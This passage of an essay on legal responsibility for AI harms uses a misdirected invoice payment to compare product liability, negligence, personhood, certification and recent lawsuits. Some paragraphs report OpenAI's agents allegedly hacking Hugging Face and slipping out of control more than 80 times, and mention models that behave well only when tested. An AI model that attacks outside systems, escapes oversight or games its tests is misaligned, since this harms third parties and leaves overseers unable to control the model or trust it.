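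Matthias's argument requires only a machine whose behaviour people cannot predict or control, and he explicitly leaves aside whether it is really intelligent. Kiener's conditions concern what people contributed and what they had a duty to prevent, so they apply whether the lorry has a human or an artificial driver. The ResQu formula would give the same result if the recommendations came from a junior colleague. Meaningful human control likewise depends on how a system responds to people's reasons and on what those people understand, not on whether we call it a tool.

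Simpson and Müller's account is in between. They apply it to systems that pursue ends set by their programmers, and suggest that people may lose the control needed for responsibility when a system can choose its own ends. But the duty to set a fair tolerance level still applies when an agent does the work. A firm that hires a bookkeeper also knows that some payments will go wrong, and should consider how those mistakes could affect its suppliers.

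Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, would avoid the question by assigning an AI system whatever obligations prove useful, without first settling what it is. They compare this to maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. This approach might help if an AI system kept running after its owner was gone. It is less necessary for the printer, because the owner and the vendor are both easy to find.

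If the invoice system were an agent that could respond to moral reasons, as a bookkeeper can, it would be a fifth candidate for blame in the printer's case. The other four would still have to answer for what they did, because the owner would have decided how much risk the printer should bear, and the assessor would have told the owner it was safe to stop checking.

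## How the law assigns responsibility

The law sometimes makes people pay for harm that nobody deserves blame for. If the invoice system sends the printer's $4,800 to another company, the firm still owes the printer, because paying the wrong party does not normally settle a debt. A court would not need to ask whether the owner had been careless, or whether the software was a tool or an agent. Liability for other losses, such as the printer's ruined business, is harder to decide and can depend on how much evidence the firm had that the system worked.

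### Persons, things and agents

Most legal systems distinguish persons, who hold rights and duties, from things, which do not. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems count as things wherever the law has ruled on the question. When a thing causes harm, courts look for a person to hold responsible, such as the manufacturer of a product or the owner of an animal. If they find nobody, they treat the harm as an "act of God" and the victim bears the loss.

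The legal division between persons and things does not match the division between agents and tools. A guide dog is an agent by most behavioural definitions, but the law treats it as a thing. A company is a legal person, although it can act only through people. Better evidence about the invoice system might persuade a philosopher to reclassify it, but the law would still treat the system as a thing.

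Lawyers also have their own meaning of "agent". The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents (quoted in Kolt, 2025, *Governing AI Agents*). The agent then owes the principal loyalty. A bookkeeper can be an agent in this sense, but the invoice system cannot, because it is not a person and cannot consent. The *Restatement* calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

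American contract law recognises "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, these programs can form contracts, which bind the people who use them. The Act's official commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool of its user. Lawyers have therefore called the same program both an agent and a tool for more than 25 years without much difficulty.

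Kolt finds agency law a useful analogy because an AI agent, like a human one, may have information its principal lacks, exceed its authority or serve someone else's interests. If a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, for example, the instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, when it must ask permission and whether it may pass work to other agents. Employers deal with such problems by rewarding good work, monitoring their staff and suing dishonest employees. Kolt doubts that these remedies will work as well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at a speed and scale people cannot follow.

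The invoice system pays certain suppliers early because they pay fees to its vendor. A bookkeeper who favored suppliers in return for fees would breach a duty of loyalty to the firm, and the firm could sue. To recover the same loss from the vendor, the firm would need to identify a duty that the vendor itself owed, probably in their contract.

### Three ways to handle harm

The law could treat a harmful AI system as a defective product, treat its acts as those of the business that uses it, or impose duties on the system itself. The table has four rows because businesses can be held responsible for an AI system in two ways.

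| Approach | What the victim has to show | Whether evidence that the system is reliable helps the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | A defect caused the harm | Sometimes |
| Negligence by the business | The business took too little care | Yes |
| Liability as for an employee | The system did something that would be careless in an employee | Not if this particular act was careless |
| Duties on the system | The system broke a legal duty | Mainly before release |

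Product liability usually falls on the manufacturer and can be strict, meaning that the victim need not prove carelessness. Florida's attorney general claimed both strict liability and negligence in a June 2026 suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). But American courts often call a design defective only if a safer one was reasonably available, which raises many of the same questions as a negligence claim. Most also exclude purely financial losses, so product liability would rarely help a firm that lost only money.

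Negligence depends on whether the business took reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. The owner made nearly the same comparison when deciding which invoices to read, but the legal test includes other people's losses as well as the owner's. An owner with good evidence of an error rate of one in 10,000, and no reason to think the printer was close to ruin, could probably show that leaving a $4,800 invoice unread was reasonable. This would be much harder to show if the error rate were one in 1,000.

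An employer, by contrast, has to pay for careless mistakes that employees make at work, however well it chose and supervised them. If courts treated the invoice system like an employee, they would examine the one payment that went wrong. If a careful bookkeeper would have noticed that the two company names differed by a word, the firm would be liable, even though the other 9,999 payments were correct.

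In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should judge AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and that using a program should not reduce the care a company owes. Many legal rules instead depend on what a defendant knew or intended. An American politician who sues for defamation, for example, has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A program that falsely accuses the politician of a crime has no such state of mind, so a publisher might escape liability by replacing its writers with software.

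Vendors can be liable alongside their customers. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a case in which job applicants accused the software company Workday of discrimination. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers using it. Workday, rather than the tool, could owe damages because the tool has no assets.

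The remaining approach is to give AI systems legal duties of their own. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", systems that would carry out crimes a human employee might refuse to commit. They want developers to design AI agents to obey a core set of laws even when users order otherwise. An invoice system designed this way would refuse if the owner told it to disguise a bribe as a consulting fee.

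O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law can impose duties on AI agents, even though agents cannot pay damages or fear prison, by working through people. For instance, it could forbid government bodies to deploy agents that nobody has shown to be law-following. Assurance then serves the purpose that punishment serves for people, so the proposal inherits assurance's problems. An agent that obeys the law only when it recognises a test would pass. Many laws also use terms such as "reasonable", which are as hard to put into a specification as "suspicious" was for invoices.

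### Personhood and its prohibition

O'Keefe and colleagues think an AI system can have duties without being a legal person, but others would make it one. Alexander and colleagues distinguish people, whose legal standing rests on facts about their nature, from "fictional" persons such as companies, which the law creates. The company is the more relevant model for liability. Under that model, an AI system with its own assets or insurance could owe compensation, and victims could sue it directly.

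Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant object in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that vendors could use such persons to avoid liability. A vendor could put each risky system into a legal person with almost no assets, and victims would win judgments that nobody could pay. Supporters reply that the law could require every such person to carry insurance. That would protect victims, but legislators could just as easily require the vendor to insure the system, so personhood would add little.

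A court could presumably reach an AI system's bank account without treating the system as a person, even if the system kept running after its owner had disappeared. Personhood might seem more useful in that situation, for which Leibo and colleagues cite the seizure of ships. But as Alexander and colleagues point out, the law does not treat a seized ship as a person. The procedure lets the court reach property whose owner is absent or unknown.

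Alexander and colleagues accept that courts may be able to manage today's liability cases while treating AI as a thing. They worry more about future systems that people may want to marry, free or leave money to. Because nobody can do these things with an object, they expect judges who try to accommodate such wishes to produce contradictory law. This is a better argument for personhood than the one about compensation, though it concerns systems that don't yet exist.

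Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws prevent a vendor from shifting liability to an AI system by treating it as a legal person, but they do not determine which human being or company has to pay. They also seem to allow the law to impose duties on AI systems without giving them rights, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose.

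### The defence that the AI did it

Companies have tried to avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

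Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, concludes from the Air Canada case that a company is as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but few judges are likely to disagree. The tribunal based its decision on Air Canada's failure to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and could produce the results would therefore have had a better defence than Air Canada, which blamed the chatbot.

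A Munich court went further in June 2026, holding Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google argued that users could check the summaries and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier notes that tests found errors in about 10 per cent of the summaries and estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 faulty ones a second. That figure assumes every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of it would be a serious legal problem if the ruling holds. On this view, a general warning that a system makes mistakes does not make users responsible for its errors, though it may help them rely on the system sensibly.

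California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault.

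The exception for foreseeability could be large, because a defendant can still use Matthias's argument about learning machines by claiming that the harm was unforeseeable instead of that the machine acted by itself. Assurance weakens this defense, since a vendor whose own tests show that similar company names cause errors cannot easily claim that such an error was unforeseeable.

In September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit relies on AB 316, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The suit faces two difficulties. The computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and AB 316 removes the defence that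 the AI acted autonomously but does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. AB 316 also refers to harm to the plaintiff, but the agents attacked Hugging Face, not the nonprofit.

California itself sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. It seeks court orders, repayment of any improper gains and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI responded that the case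 targets a problem that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). As of early December, no court has ruled on the claims.

As part of its case, California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety work when it described secure test environments and constant monitoring, and that the company broke its own policies. The state also alleges that OpenAI, after publicly disclosing 27 incidents, admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If the state is right, a company can be liable for claiming more assurance than it has, as well as for any harm its systems do.

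### Where assurance changes the outcome

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is a clear example of assurance moving responsibility from one person to another. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road. The official safety principles must aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

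While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. They become responsible again if the car signals them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed, and they remain responsible throughout for things such as insurance. The regulator can fine the authorised entity, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. An injured person can claim from the car's insurer under an earlier Act without proving a defect, and the insurer may then claim against whoever was at fault. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

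Authorisation changes the legal status of the person in the car, who is no longer the driver, but the car is still legally a thing. This is as close as the law comes to the idea that enough assurance changes what a system is. The driver of an equally safe car without authorisation would be fully responsible. If the regulator found that a manufacturer's test results were unsound and withdrew the authorisation, the person at the wheel would again be responsible for driving, even though the software had not changed.

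The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including cloud software, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, its cybersecurity, and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects it.

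Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence for defects that come from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If a carmaker sends out an update that makes braking worse, it is liable for the resulting injuries just as if it had sold the car with bad brakes. A manufacturer that updates its product therefore needs evidence about each new version.

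Manufacturers keep a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance of a method that others had published. The relevant period lasts as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control. Developers who keep updating their models will therefore find it harder to use this defence as researchers find better ways to detect problems, such as a model that behaves well only when tested. Member states may abolish the defence.

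Assurance records also matter in court. A claimant with a plausible case can ask for the manufacturer's evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A well-kept assurance case may therefore help the manufacturer even if it reveals some weaknesses.

### How much a lawyer has to check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers to check an AI tool's output in proportion to the tool and the task. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, explains that a lawyer may check less when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". For example, if a firm wants AI summaries of 2,000 contracts and its lawyers have already compared a smaller set of summaries with the contracts and found them accurate, the opinion does not necessarily require them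 to read all the remaining contracts.

The opinion does not specify how large the smaller set should be. If the lawyers check 100 summaries and find no errors, the 3/*n* rule excludes only error rates above 3 per cent, so the full set could still contain dozens of bad summaries. That might be tolerable in a first survey of the contracts, but not if one missed clause could stop a merger.

Williams equates the lawyer's duty with what researchers call appropriate reliance, accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To do this, lawyers need to know how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to notice them. Studies of commercial legal research tools have found that they give incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of questions. But such studies test particular tools at one point in time and don't measure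 how serious or noticeable the errors are. Williams thinks New York's courts and bar associations have responded by demanding training, checklists and careful review in place of the missing evidence.

Careful review can also miss omissions. A lawyer can look up every case that a draft cites and still not know that it left out the most important one. To find that out, the lawyer has to repeat the research. Testing the tool beforehand on questions with known answers might show how often it misses such cases, so Opinion 512's attention to testing is sensible.

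Testing an AI system does not remove the duty to review what goes to court. In 2026, New York adopted a model rule, which individual judges may apply, requiring people who use AI to review their filings carefully and make sure they contain no invented cases. California has gone further with a law that forbids lawyers to hand over core legal work entirely to AI, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). A California lawyer would apparently have to take part in that work even if the AI had an excellent error rate.

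### The misdirected $4,800

The invoice system's mistake leads to several claims. The printer can demand its $4,800 from the firm, whatever evidence the firm had about the software. The firm can usually demand its money back from the company that received it by mistake, if that company still has it. The printer will find it harder to recover the value of its business, because damages for breach of contract generally cover only losses that were foreseeable when the parties made the contract. Its case would be stronger if it had warned the owner beforehand that one missed payment would ruin it.

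The firm may also want to recover its losses from the vendor. The EU directive will not help, because it compensates only individuals, and only for injury and certain damage to property and data. It excludes property used solely for business. AB 316 would stop a vendor in California from arguing that the software acted by itself, but the firm would still need to prove that the vendor had breached a duty.

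The firm's remaining option is a claim under the contract. If the vendor promised at most one wrong payment in 10,000, a single error does not break the promise. A system that only just met that rate would average five errors a year and make nine or more in about 7 per cent of years, so the firm would need about ten wrong payments in a year before the count alone was good evidence of a breach. It would do better to negotiate a term requiring the vendor to refund each wrong payment, whatever the error rate.

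The law firm whose analysis PYMNTS reports warns that contracts between vendors and businesses do not bind consumers or regulators. They do not bind the printer either. If the vendor knew that similar names caused errors and concealed it, the disclaimer the owner signed would not stop the printer from suing, though courts are often reluctant to award purely financial losses to someone who had no contract with the defendant.

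### Whether certification should reduce liability

California considered three ways to assign responsibility while drafting SB 813, a bill on independent assessors of AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version, which would have protected developers and users of a certified system from claims for injury or property damage unless their misconduct was intentional. The committee imagined a company that notices serious faults in its certified driving software but sends its cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under that version, the family could have recovered nothing from the company or the developer.

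After that analysis, the bill's author agreed to a weaker version. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but victims could have challenged this with evidence. The presumption would have protected only developers, so the family could have sued the car company in the ordinary way.

The version that became law in September 2026 gives certification even less effect. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, an audit that met the relevant standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. A jury would hear both that an assessor had approved the driving software and that the company had noticed faults in it.

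Assessment is voluntary under California's law, and the state has until 2028 to publish its criteria for assessors. Assessors may take payment from the companies they assess, but the amount cannot depend on the result. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 2029. Illinois instead requires yearly independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

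There is a reasonable case for giving certified systems more legal protection. Assessment costs money, and companies may not volunteer for it without a legal benefit. A jury that sees only the accident may also judge a sensible decision harshly in hindsight. Supporters of the early bill added that independent experts could revise their standards faster than legislators could, and that developers would gain legal certainty.

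American law already protects the makers of some approved products from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that has passed the federal regulator's most thorough review, if the manufacturer kept to the approved design. The regulator spent an average of about 1,200 hours on each such review. The comparison with the early version of SB 813 is weak because its assessors would have been private organisations competing for clients.

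The committee feared that this competition would push assessors to lower their standards, because developers would prefer less strict assessors. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become an assessor. The committee also thought that immunity would discourage companies from looking for problems after certification, because they could not be guilty of intentional misconduct over problems they did not know about. This objection is more serious, because much of the evidence about an AI system comes from its use, and a company with immunity has less reason to collect it.

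A legal shield may also be unnecessary as a reward for good assurance. Suppose the vendor sells the invoice system to 10,000 firms and has to refund every wrong payment. If each firm has five errors a year, averaging $1,000 each, the refunds cost the vendor $50 million a year. If an assessor finds a fault and fixing it halves the error rate, the vendor saves $25 million a year. With immunity, the vendor would save nothing from the fix, and the firms would still bear the remaining losses. The refunds would add roughly $5,000 a year to the price each firm pays for the software, but the firms already lose that much to wrong payments.

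The enacted version of SB 813 therefore seems the best of the three. It lets a court weigh an assessment according to what the assessor examined and how much the system has changed since.

If legislators wanted to protect certified developers from lawsuits, they could still compensate the victims. The United States does this for childhood vaccines. People injured by a vaccine claim first from a public fund, and a small tax on each dose pays for it. A similar charge on certified AI systems could have kept the printer in business without anyone having to prove that the owner, the vendor or the assessor had been careless.
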